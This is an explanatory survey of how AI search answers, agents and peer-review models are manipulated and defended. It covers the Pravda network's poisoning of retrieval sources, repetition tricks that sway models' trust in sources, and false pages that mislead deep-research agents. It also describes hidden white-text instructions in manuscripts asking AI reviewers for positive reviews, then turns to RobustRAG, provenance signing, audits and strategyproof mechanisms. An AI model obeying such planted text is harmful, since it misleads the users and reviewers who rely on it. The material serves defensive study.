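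DFRLab supports its warning by citing Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 documents can compromise a model of any size they tested. But they trained the models to respond to a rare trigger phrase, and no other document contradicted that response. Anyone trying to change a model's output about the war in Ukraine has to compete with a vast amount of honest coverage.

Developers can remove the Pravda network's sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out domains under EU sanctions, including the network's. Removing their content after training requires expensive retraining, whereas a developer can block a site from search results at any time. Developers have to keep updating the blocklist, though, because the network keeps adding domains. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then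 began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

Links can also give the network a better reputation than it deserves. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia cites the network's domains, and TrustRank would pass trust along such links. Even news stories that expose the network may help it. An auditor quoted by Marchl and colleagues suggested that these stories often link to the network, and PageRank counts those links as endorsements.

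Newer tests show that chatbots usually, but not reliably, resist state propaganda. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, and on average the chatbots debunked about three quarters of them. They failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries in search engines failed more often. In April 2026, Marchl and colleagues found that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. With only 20 answers, each one changes the rate by five percentage points.

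### Which sources models find convincing

When retrieved pages disagree, the model needs a way to choose between them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and named different invented sources. Most models favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

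Repetition overturned this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and the government's once, all the models switched to the user's version, although the second copy added no evidence. When they showed the user's table once and named two users who supported it, the models mostly kept the government's version. The models therefore responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources, which favors anyone who can publish the same story on 300 websites.

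Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model to give the same answers with and without repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources.

A source's apparent authority affects whether agents follow its claims. In *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed a false claim 84.0% of the time when it appeared in a trade publication's review and 54.3% of the time when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources can completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to correct these preferences.

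Models can also adopt false conclusions from documents they are able to identify as misleading. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote thousands of documents that supported false conclusions and kept only those that five models with access to search all identified as misleading. When they added one of these documents to an agent's search results, the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Asking the agent to verify its evidence, or having a second agent check the finished report, lowered this share but not to zero.

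The document's position in the search results made almost no difference to whether agents adopted the false conclusion. In one comparison, they adopted it 66.2% of the time when the document was near the top and 64.5% of the time when it was near the bottom. The agents were largely ignoring the search engine's ranking, which reflects decades of work against spam.

### Combining separate answers

Developers can limit the influence of any one page by having the model read each page separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage without seeing the others, so a false passage can corrupt only the answer based on it. One version then counts how many answers contain each keyword and writes a final answer from the common ones.

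On the RealtimeQA question set, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, its answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages. Real attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against ordinary RAG succeeded about 10% of the time against RobustRAG.

Keywords summarize long answers poorly, and RobustRAG treats all passages as equally reliable. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a separate answer for each page, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives only those pages to the language model. If pages 1, 2 and 4 name one car as the country's bestseller and pages 3 and 5 name another, the system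 keeps pages 1, 2 and 4. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.

Shen and colleagues tested this with ten retrieved pages, one of which carried hidden instructions to the model. They report similar trends for pages with false statements. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini, where biographies have a score out of 100:

| Task and method | No attack | First page altered | Tenth page altered |
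|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RealtimeQA, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, ordinary RAG | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG barely reduces answer quality when nobody attacks, unlike most of the defenses considered so far, but it needs an extra model call for each page.

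For larger searches, Shen and colleagues draw small random samples of pages, favoring higher-ranked ones, and compare the resulting answers. With 50 pages, the first gets about 10% of the draws and the last about 0.06%. This makes the system safer against spam at the bottom of the list but more dependent on the pages at the top. When the much smaller Mistral-7B wrote the answers, accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72% without an attack. It stayed at 72% when an attacker altered the last page but fell to 54% when the attacker altered the first.

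The method's guarantees also assume that most pages are honest. If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake, they hold only when the attacker controls fewer than half of the pages. For an imperfect checker, the proof covers attackers who control at most a fifth. In a data void with two honest pages and three false ones that agree, the system would discard the honest pages. Publishing the same claim on several sites is a form of Sybil attack. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which ten agents became worse at recognizing suspicious evidence when false pages supported one another.

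Newer defenses have not removed this weakness. *PRA-RAG* (2026) combines many small subsets of the retrieved texts, but in its standard test only one text in eight is false. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) describes a benchmark of seven defenses against 13 kinds of poisoning. In that benchmark, combinations of defenses did better than single ones but still left some risk.

### Signed provenance

Blocking a source or giving it more weight works only if the system knows where a page or image came from, and a manipulator can lie about that. One of the false claims in NewsGuard's tests came from a video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported the story. Claude repeated the claim and cited a Pravda site.

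Content Credentials are meant to make such impersonation harder. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a manifest, which records who made the file, what tools they used, and how they edited it. It also computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint and manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. If someone later changes the file, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one.

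A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this record and that the signed content hasn't changed since, but not that the signer was honest, that the scene wasn't staged, or that the caption is right. For an AI system, its main use is to connect a file to the right publisher, so that the system can judge the file by that publisher's reputation. The standard covers text as well as images, audio and video, according to the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*.

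Many credentials disappear before anyone can check them. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* notes that platforms often strip the metadata when they process an upload. Anyone can also remove it by taking a screenshot.

C2PA (2026) says that thousands of companies and organizations implement or contribute to its standard, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. Signed files are still rare. By July 2026, IPTC, a news technology group, had found manifests in 15 of the 6,845 images it had collected, or 0.22% (*C2PA content credentials*). PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticized Samsung because its Galaxy S25 phones added credentials to AI-edited images but not to ordinary photos.

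So few files are signed that a missing signature is almost no evidence that a file is fake. Suppose that 0.22% of genuine images carry a signature and no fakes do. A missing signature then multiplies the odds that an image is fake by only 1.002. If 95% of genuine images carried one, the factor would be 20, and a video with *Le Point*'s logo but no signature from the magazine would look suspicious.

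Even universal signing would not prevent most of the manipulation described in this section. Germain did publish the page about hot dogs, and a planted Reddit comment is in fact on Reddit. If RT signed every article it published, an assistant could be sure that the articles came from RT, but it would still have to work out whether they were true.

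## Audits and penalties for false inputs

A signature can prove who made a claim, but someone still has to check whether the claim is true. Lenders ask applicants for payslips, exam boards watch candidates, and tax authorities audit returns. A designer who checks some inputs and punishes false ones makes faking less profitable without changing the scoring rule. Faking then pays only if

**gain > direct cost + chance of detection × penalty**

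Suppose a false claim brings a participant a gain of 100 and costs 20 to make. A participant who is caught loses the gain of 100 and a further 300, such as through a fine, for a total penalty of 400. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 80, which equals the gain minus the cost of making the claim. Any higher chance removes the incentive to fake. If the designer only corrected false claims and charged no fine, the penalty would be 100, and the designer would have to catch more than 80% of fakes to remove the incentive.

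Participants are easier to deter when they have an honest alternative. If someone could get the same gain by spending 60 on real improvement, faking would save only 40, and a 10% chance of detection would be enough to deter them.

Checks also flag honest people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 participants submit fakes, and a check flags 90% of fakes and 1% of honest inputs. It flags 90 manipulators and 99 honest participants, so more than half of the people it punishes are innocent. At a penalty of 400 each, those 99 people lose 39,600 in total. That averages 4 per honest participant, but the whole loss falls on 1% of them. If the penalty deters everyone from faking, the check still flags about 100 people, all of them innocent.

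### Choosing the rule and the audits together

Most models of strategic classification give the designer only a scoring rule, so a signal that is easy to fake has to lose weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the designer choose a linear rule, a chance of detection for each fakeable signal, and a penalty. A participant who falls short of the threshold can improve, fake a signal or give up. If costs are linear, the price of faking a signal is

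**shortfall × unit cost of faking / weight + chance of detection × penalty**

In one example, a loan applicant is one point short, each signal has a weight of 1, and the penalty is 2. The applicant can either earn a credential, which nobody can fake, or lie about income or assets.

| Way to reach the threshold | Direct cost | Price with 5% detection | Price with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
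| Inflate income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Misreport assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant misreports assets when the lender detects 5% of false reports, but earns the credential when it detects 40%. Detection rates of 15% for income and 20% for assets would already make faking cost at least as much as the credential. The lender has to check both, because if it detected 20% of false asset figures but only 5% of false incomes, the applicant would inflate income instead.

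Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the scoring rule affects the audit problem only through what people would save by faking. The designer can therefore work in two steps, first finding the best audit levels for each candidate rule given these savings, then picking the rule with the best overall result. The two choices still affect each other. For example, doubling the weight on assets would halve the misreporting needed to cover the same shortfall, so the saving would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 and the necessary detection rate from 20% to 25%.

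Audits can restore the value of a signal that the designer would otherwise have to discount or drop. In the earlier example, where bad sellers could buy five stars for 0.3, the designer had to narrow the gap between good and bad sellers' scores and accept an error of about 0.12. If the designer could detect 35% of bought stars and impose a penalty of 2, buying them would no longer be worthwhile even with scores of 1 and 0, and the error would fall to zero. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that audits that never flag honest people can recover the entire value of a signal like this. Stars have a maximum, so the designer can't demand more of them. The school that raised its threshold to 140 books had no such limit and could avoid mistakes without audits, but audits might have spared qualified families the cost of 39 useless books.

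In the recurring model, this kind of audit imposes a fixed expected penalty for faking. Suppose *m* = 1, half the participants can't fake the signal, and the rest have a skill of 2, so *k* = 1. A skilled participant who believes the weight is *b* gains *b*² from manipulation after subtracting its direct cost, and stops if the expected penalty is at least that much.

| Expected penalty | Highest weight at which nobody fakes | Loss |
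|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without audits, the best published weight had a loss of 0.289. If the expected penalty is below about 0.21, stopping all faking would require such a low weight that the designer would do better to tolerate some.

### How much to check and how hard to punish

Once the expected penalty is high enough to stop manipulation, further checks only flag more honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove, in a version of their model with one signal, that accuracy peaks when there is just enough auditing to stop manipulation. With much heavier auditing, even qualified people stop applying. In the opening example, honest participants would stay away if their chance of a false alarm exceeded 25%, because the expected penalty would then outweigh the gain of 100.

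A designer can get the same deterrence from rare, severe penalties or frequent, mild ones. Suppose the false-alarm rate is always one twentieth of the detection rate. With 20% detection and a penalty of 400, 1% of honest participants lose 400. With 80% detection and a penalty of 100, 4% of them lose 100. Manipulators expect to lose 80 in both cases, and honest participants lose 4 on average. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose the severe penalty because it saves on inspections. If one large loss does more harm than four losses a quarter of the size, society may be better off with milder penalties and more inspections.

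Some manipulation will usually remain even with audits. If the designer audits everyone at the same rate, the people with the most to lose stop first, and catching enough of the others may cost more than it is worth. Audits can also be hard to plan when people have different ways to cheat, because stopping one person means closing every method that person could profitably use. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this problem is computationally intractable in general if the designer has a fixed inspection budget. If the designer instead pays for each unit of inspection and cares only about deterrence, the problem can be solved efficiently.

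The experiments are simulations on an artificial population, so they don't show how real applicants would respond. Audits never made the best available result worse, even when they flagged some honest people. When large fakes were easier to detect than small ones, participants spread their faking over several signals. Audits stopped helping only if even large fakes escaped detection. They also helped less when faking a signal partly improved the person's real quality.

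The model assumes that the designer announces the audit rates and sticks to them, that participants apply once, and that nobody can appeal. If audits are secret, participants respond to the detection rate they expect. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti consider the case where participants underestimate the true rate, which weakens deterrence.

### Repeated tests

Designers can sometimes discourage faking without catching anyone, because fake improvements don't last. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, study a series of tests that rise in difficulty and reward. Each test can promote a participant, demote them, or make no decision if the evidence is unclear. Faking raises the test score as much as real improvement does, and takes less effort per point. But real improvement carries over to the next test, though some of it fades,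 whereas participants have to repeat the effort of faking for every test.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone needs ten extra points on every test. Each fake point takes 1 unit of effort, each real point takes 2, and 80% of real skill lasts until the next test. Faking takes 10 units per test, while improvement takes 20 for the first test and 4 for each later test to replace the skill that has faded. Faking takes less effort over two tests (20 units against 24), but improvement takes less over three (28 against 30).

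Huang and colleagues prove that if the thresholds rise gradually, a person who never fakes can do better in the long run than one who never improves. Badly chosen thresholds have the opposite effect and let completely unqualified people reach high levels. Participants must also care about later tests, since anyone who looks only at the next one will fake, which is easier than improving. The method therefore suits careers or long-term borrowing better than websites that a spammer plans to abandon in a month.

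### Google's rule on manipulating AI answers

Google penalizes manipulation by lowering a site's ranking or removing it from search results. Search Engine Land noted that Google's definition of spam used to cover attempts to deceive users or rank content highly. On May 15, 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search, which Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls a clarification that the spam policies apply to all of Google Search. Google detects violations with automated systems and, when needed, human review. It may also take broader action against people who create new sites to keep breaking the rules.

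The June spam update was the first after this change. By early October, Google had released four spam updates in 2026, compared with one in all of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*. The article also reports signs that AI Overviews have become less responsive to articles in which companies recommend themselves, though other companies still openly sell mentions to influence AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (2026) relays an explanation from a Google event that there is far more new content and that Google now uses AI to catch more of the spam. Google said it filters out 40 billion spam pages a day, which indicates the scale of the problem but not how often manipulation still succeeds.

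On October 26, Google extended its guidance on user-written spam to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, AI-generated content or web apps, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Indexing Advice For Shareable Pages To Spam Guide*. The guide advises platforms to keep pages out of search results by default if they are meant only for people with a link. It also advises them to look for sudden increases in public pages, or a few users who create a large share of them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* interprets the change as a sign that Google may penalize platforms for what their users publish.

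Penalizing platforms makes some sense, because a platform has traffic to lose even if the spammer does not. Platforms can reduce the gain from spam instead of punishing it. Google's *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform* recommends hiding new users' posts from search engines until those users have built a reputation. A spammer's first post then has little value even if nobody recognizes it as spam, but honest newcomers' useful posts also stay out of search results.

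### Planted text that reads like advice

A lender can check a stated income against a payslip, but a comment that recommends a roadside-assistance service may contain no fact to check and may be spam only because somebody paid for it. Southern (2026) makes this point about the recommendations planted in the Cornell study in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

A check that can't distinguish paid comments from sincere ones will flag both equally often. In the opening example, deterring manipulators requires a 20% chance of detection, so 20% of honest commenters would also lose 400. Someone who posts a tip to help strangers gains very little from it, so the check would drive them away long before it deterred a spammer who expects to earn 100.

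Platforms can get better evidence from how accounts behave. Google's guide suggests looking at people's browsers and the user names they choose at sign-up, which may link accounts presented as unrelated. This works against someone who runs hundreds of accounts, but not against a business owner who writes one comment under an old account.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific conferences have faced manipulation that is much easier to prove. Some reviewers ask a language model to assess papers, and some authors have hidden instructions to that model in white or tiny text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 preprints with such instructions. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, two both requests, and three a detailed outline of the review.

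In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found a handful of accepted papers containing hidden prompts meant to get favorable reviews from language models. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls this scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were forbidden to write reviews with language models, and compares it to trying to bribe a reviewer who isn't supposed to accept bribes. Because the conference was about a week away, the organizers let the papers stand and reported the authors to ICML's board.

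The penalties have since become harsher. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the 2026 conference to reject every submission by an author of a paper with hidden instructions, whether or not all the authors knew about them. Another major conference, ICLR, treats hidden instructions as collusion if they lead to a positive AI-written review. Hidden text is easy to add, but organizers can find much of it by searching the files. These penalties should therefore deter authors who know about them, but they also punish co-authors who did nothing wrong.

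ICML used the same trick to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper for any model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, that belonged to 398 of these reviewers.

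People checked every case by hand, and Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. A low error rate matters when violations are rare. At a conference of this size, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews would have produced roughly 800 false alarms, about as many as the violations ICML found. But the method mainly catches careless reviewers, because it was public for almost the whole review period and anyone who knew about it could remove the instruction or rewrite the review.

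NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026. Some reviewers noticed them, and the organizers had to tell those reviewers not to penalize the papers, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Hidden instructions can therefore make an innocent author look guilty when someone else added them to the file.

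Authors can also influence AI reviewers without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. A search for hidden text would miss this rewriting, and a conference could hardly forbid authors to improve their wording. A penalty for one kind of manipulation may make another more attractive, as with the loan applicant who switches from assets to income.

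### When penalties don't reach the manipulator

An anonymous spammer with a disposable account has no reputation to lose and is unlikely to pay a fine. They risk only the lost gain, as in the opening example without a fine, so the designer has to catch at least 80% of fakes. A harsher penalty doesn't lower that threshold if the designer can't impose it.

Penalties can also encourage people to frame their rivals. A company could plant crude praise for a competitor on dozens of forums to try to get the competitor penalized. If this costs 20 and the competitor loses 400, framing may be a better investment than self-promotion. Since April 2026, Google may use spam reports from the public as a basis for manual penalties, so the company could also report the posts it had planted. Site owners can appeal to Google, but an innocent owner may find it hard to prove who wrote an anonymous comment. A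 search engine could ignore suspicious text instead of punishing whoever benefits from it. Framing would then achieve nothing, but real manipulators who were caught would again lose only what they had gained from the manipulation.

National borders also limit penalties. A search engine can demote a foreign propaganda network in its own results but has little chance of collecting a fine from it. Even a demotion may apply only in some places. Google's site reputation penalties, for example, no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area. Conferences can penalize people across borders more easily because researchers publish under their own names. ICML may share rule-breakers' names with other conferences and journals that ask, so an author caught at one conference may have trouble publishing at others.

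## Rules under which honest reporting is the best strategy

Audits work only if they catch false inputs, and penalties don't reach everyone. For some kinds of input, a designer can instead choose a strategyproof rule, under which no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Economists call the search for such rules mechanism design. The designer can publish the rule in full, because knowing it doesn't help anyone manipulate it.

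### The median

Suppose five people rate a product 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and each wants the published score to be as close as possible to their own rating. The mean and the median are both 6. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 6.4, closer to the 8 this rater wants, but the median stays at 6.

When ratings are combined by taking their median, no rater can get a better result by lying. If a rater's true rating is above the median, reporting any other number above the median leaves the result unchanged, and reporting one below it can only push the result down, further from what the rater wants. The same argument works in reverse for raters below the median, and a rater whose true rating is the median already has the ideal result. The proof requires only single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one ideal result and likes results less the further they are from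 it in either direction.

Groups can't gain either. To raise the median, at least one person who wanted a score of 6 or less would have to report more than 6, and that person would be worse off.

The median is less precise than the mean when everyone is honest. If ratings are normally distributed around the true quality, the median of a large sample has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean. A site that uses the median therefore needs about 157 ratings to match the precision of 100 averaged ones.

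The guarantee also depends on what raters want. A seller's friend wants a score of 10 whatever the product is like, so by reporting 10 the friend is honest about that wish but not about the product's quality. If the rater who would have given a 4 is such a friend and reports 10 instead, the median rises from 6 to 7.

Honest reporting is harder to achieve when participants describe themselves and all want the highest possible score, as loan applicants do. If two statements took no effort to make and couldn't be checked, but led to different scores, everyone would make the one that scored higher. A strategyproof rule therefore has to ignore such statements, unless the designer can use something else, such as payments or other people's reports.

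### Auctions and payments

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 10, 8 and 5. If all bid honestly, the first wins and pays 8. Bidders' own bids determine whether they win, but not the price they pay. Bidding above one's value changes the outcome only when the highest rival bid lies between that value and one's own bid, and the winner then pays more than the item is worth to them. Bidding below one's value can only make the bidder miss a profitable purchase.

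The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this to more complicated choices. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the value that the others lose because of their participation. Suppose a search page has two advertising positions, which bring 100 and 50 clicks, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 5. The first advertiser gets the top position and the second gets the lower one.

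Without the first advertiser, the other two would receive clicks worth 800 and 250, a total of 1,050. With it, they receive only 400. The first advertiser therefore pays the difference, 650, for clicks worth 1,000 and gains 350. If it pretended to value a click at 7, it would get the lower position, pay 250 and gain only 250.

Honesty is best because each advertiser's net gain equals the total value to everyone minus an amount that the advertiser can't affect. This would not hold if each advertiser instead paid the next-highest bid per click. The first advertiser would then gain 200 by bidding honestly and 250 by bidding 7.

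Honest bidding is the best strategy under VCG only because of the payments. If positions were free, every advertiser would exaggerate the value of a click. Charging for places in a search engine's ordinary results would turn them into advertising. Even then, the bids would reflect only what a visitor is worth to the website, so a profitable scam could outbid a good shop while bidding honestly.

### The limit on voting rules

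Suppose nine people vote for one of three options. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, A, C, and two rank them C, B, A. If everyone votes for their favorite, A wins with four votes. But if the two supporters of C vote for B instead, B beats A by five votes to four.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that every voting rule without randomness can be manipulated if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. The only exception is a dictatorship, where one voter's favorite always wins. The median rule avoids this result by restricting which preferences voters may have, and auctions avoid it by using payments.

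### Learning from reported labels

Machine learning systems often learn from labels supplied by parties with a stake in the results. For example, the clothing company Zara used store managers' requests in its demand forecasts, and managers often inflated their requests when popular items were scarce, according to *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

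Suppose stores of sizes 1, 2 and 3 have true demands of 10, 10 and 40, and head office fits a straight line to the managers' reports. Each manager wants an accurate forecast for their own store. Ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, forecasts 5, 20 and 35 if everyone reports honestly. The third manager can raise their store's forecast to 40 by reporting 46. The others can respond in the same way, and the reports will never settle, because no straight line matches all three true demands.

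After earlier work by others on fitting lines to self-interested reports, *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) studied such incentives in a general machine learning framework. It shows that, under mild assumptions, people have a reason to be honest if each cares about the prediction at a single point and the designer minimizes the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. In the example, minimizing absolute errors gives forecasts of 10, 25 and 40. The second manager is unhappy with 25 but can't change it, because the same line gives the smallest total error whatever that manager reports.

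If the designer also judges the result by absolute error, ensuring honesty adds no error, since the rule finds the best possible line. If the designer uses squared error, the total rises from 150 to 225. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2020) prove that every strategyproof method at least doubles the squared error in some cases, so any method that always comes close to least squares can be manipulated.

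Until recently, the best known guarantee allowed the squared error to grow in proportion to the number of people. Huang and colleagues improve on this by giving more weight to reports at points where the model's predictions can vary most. The squared error of their method is at most *d* + 1 times that of least squares on honest data, where *d* is the number of coefficients in the model. For a straight line, *d* is 2, so the squared error is at most three times as large. They prove that no strategyproof rule has a better worst-case guarantee, even one that picks at random among strategyproof rules.

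A weaker guarantee, that people don't gain on average by lying, allows a smaller loss if they care about absolute error. The designer randomly selects about half as many people as there are coefficients, fits their reports exactly, and uses least squares to choose the rest of the fit. The selected people already get what they want, and the others have limited influence. For a straight line, this lowers the factor from 3 to 1.5. This doesn't help if people care about squared error.

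Huang and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof alternative. But all these results assume that people want accurate predictions. A homeowner who wants the lowest possible property valuation has no reason to be honest under any of these methods.

### Learning from human feedback

Developers often train AI assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which labelers compare pairs of answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. A labeler with a political or commercial agenda might misreport their preferences.

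*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labelers and two features. The first labeler values only the first feature, and the second labeler values only the second. Answer A has ½ of each feature, while answer B has ¾ of the first and none of the second. A is worth 1 to the two labelers together and B is worth ¾, so a system that maximizes total value chooses A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, A seems to be worth ½ and the system chooses B. The first labeler's benefit then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second labeler's falls from ½ to 0.

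In the worst case, one strategic labeler can destroy almost all the value the system could have provided, however many honest labelers there are. The labeler does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about.

Preventing manipulation completely can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the achievable average benefit, or 10% with ten labelers. The proof treats the labelers as voters and the system's possible behaviors as options. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result then implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one labeler or choose between two fixed options. That labeler may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be nearly worthless.

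To get around this limit, they make further assumptions and accept a small incentive to lie. Their algorithm estimates how much each labeler values each feature, along with a margin of error. It takes the median across labelers for each feature, then chooses the behavior that would do best if the estimates were wrong in the most unfavorable way.

Suppose a third labeler in the example agrees with the second. The first labeler can still get B chosen under the total-value rule by claiming to dislike the second feature twice as strongly as they like the first feature. But the median rule chooses A whatever the first labeler reports, because the median value is always 0 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

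Leaving out constants, slowly growing terms and a measure of how well the data cover the possible behaviors, the algorithm's loss is at most

**√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)**

where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeler. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as labelers are added. The second comes from estimation error. To keep it constant while doubling the number of labelers, the designer needs four times as many comparisons from each. The possible gain from lying also shrinks as *n* grows.

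The theory assumes that each labeler's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the system can adjust every feature independently. Real language models are unlikely to meet the second condition because more detailed answers, for example, are usually longer. The median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. If three labelers give a feature values of 0, 0 and 9, the median is 0.

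### Paying for reports that nobody can check

If the truth eventually becomes known, a designer can reward accuracy. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies forecasters who may misreport their beliefs to gain influence over an algorithm that combines predictions. It presents algorithms that make honesty the best strategy for forecasters who don't plan ahead. On data from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, these algorithms did about as well as standard ones that lack this guarantee.

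A website that collects restaurant reviews has no way to check whether a meal was good. If it paid reviewers for agreeing with one another, someone who had a bad meal at a popular restaurant would say it was good. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve this with peer prediction, which pays each reviewer according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's.

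In their example, half of all products are high quality and satisfy 85% of buyers, while the rest satisfy 45%. A buyer with a good experience should expect another buyer to have one with a probability of 71.2%. After a bad experience, the probability is 53.6%. The site works out the probability implied by each report and pays the rater the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the other rater actually said. Adding $2 to keep the payments positive gives this table:

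| Report | Other rater says "good" | Other rater says "bad" | Average after a good experience | Average after a bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $1.66 | $0.76 | $1.40 | $1.24 |
| "Bad" | $1.38 | $1.23 | $1.33 | $1.31 |

When a rater has a bad experience, the other rater is still more likely to say "good", but reporting "bad" pays the first rater 7 cents more on average. Honesty is therefore the best strategy if the other rater is honest. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be the best strategy whatever the other rater does.

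### When everyone gives the same answer

If all raters say "good" regardless of their experience, each gets $1.66, compared with an average of $1.37 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the only honest rater, so this is an equilibrium too, but the reports contain no information. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty typically isn't the highest-paying equilibrium in peer prediction and shows how to change the payments so that it is.

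Another defense compares reports across several products. The site pays two raters $1 if their reports on the same product agree and deducts $1 if their reports on two different products agree. Raters who always say "good" earn nothing on average. With the probabilities above, honest raters agree 62.5% of the time about the same product and 54.5% of the time about different ones, so they earn 8 cents on average. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains such methods as paying for the information one person's reports contain about another's. Distorting one's reports can only reduce that information.

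But raters could agree to swap the words "good" and "bad", which would earn them the same 8 cents. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that a large class of mechanisms can't pay honest raters strictly more than raters who coordinate such a relabeling. Raters could also base their reports on a visible feature, such as packaging color. If half the products have blue packaging and everyone reports "good" for those and "bad" for the rest, raters always agree about the same product and agree half the time about different ones. They earn 50 cents, far more than honest raters, without trying any of the products.

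### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction in its original form requires the designer to know how experiences are related. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer's score is

**ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted)**

where the average is a geometric mean. The method therefore rewards answers that are more common than people expected. Suppose 40% of people admit to exaggerating their tax deductions and the average prediction was 30%. "Yes" then scores ln(40/30), or 0.29.

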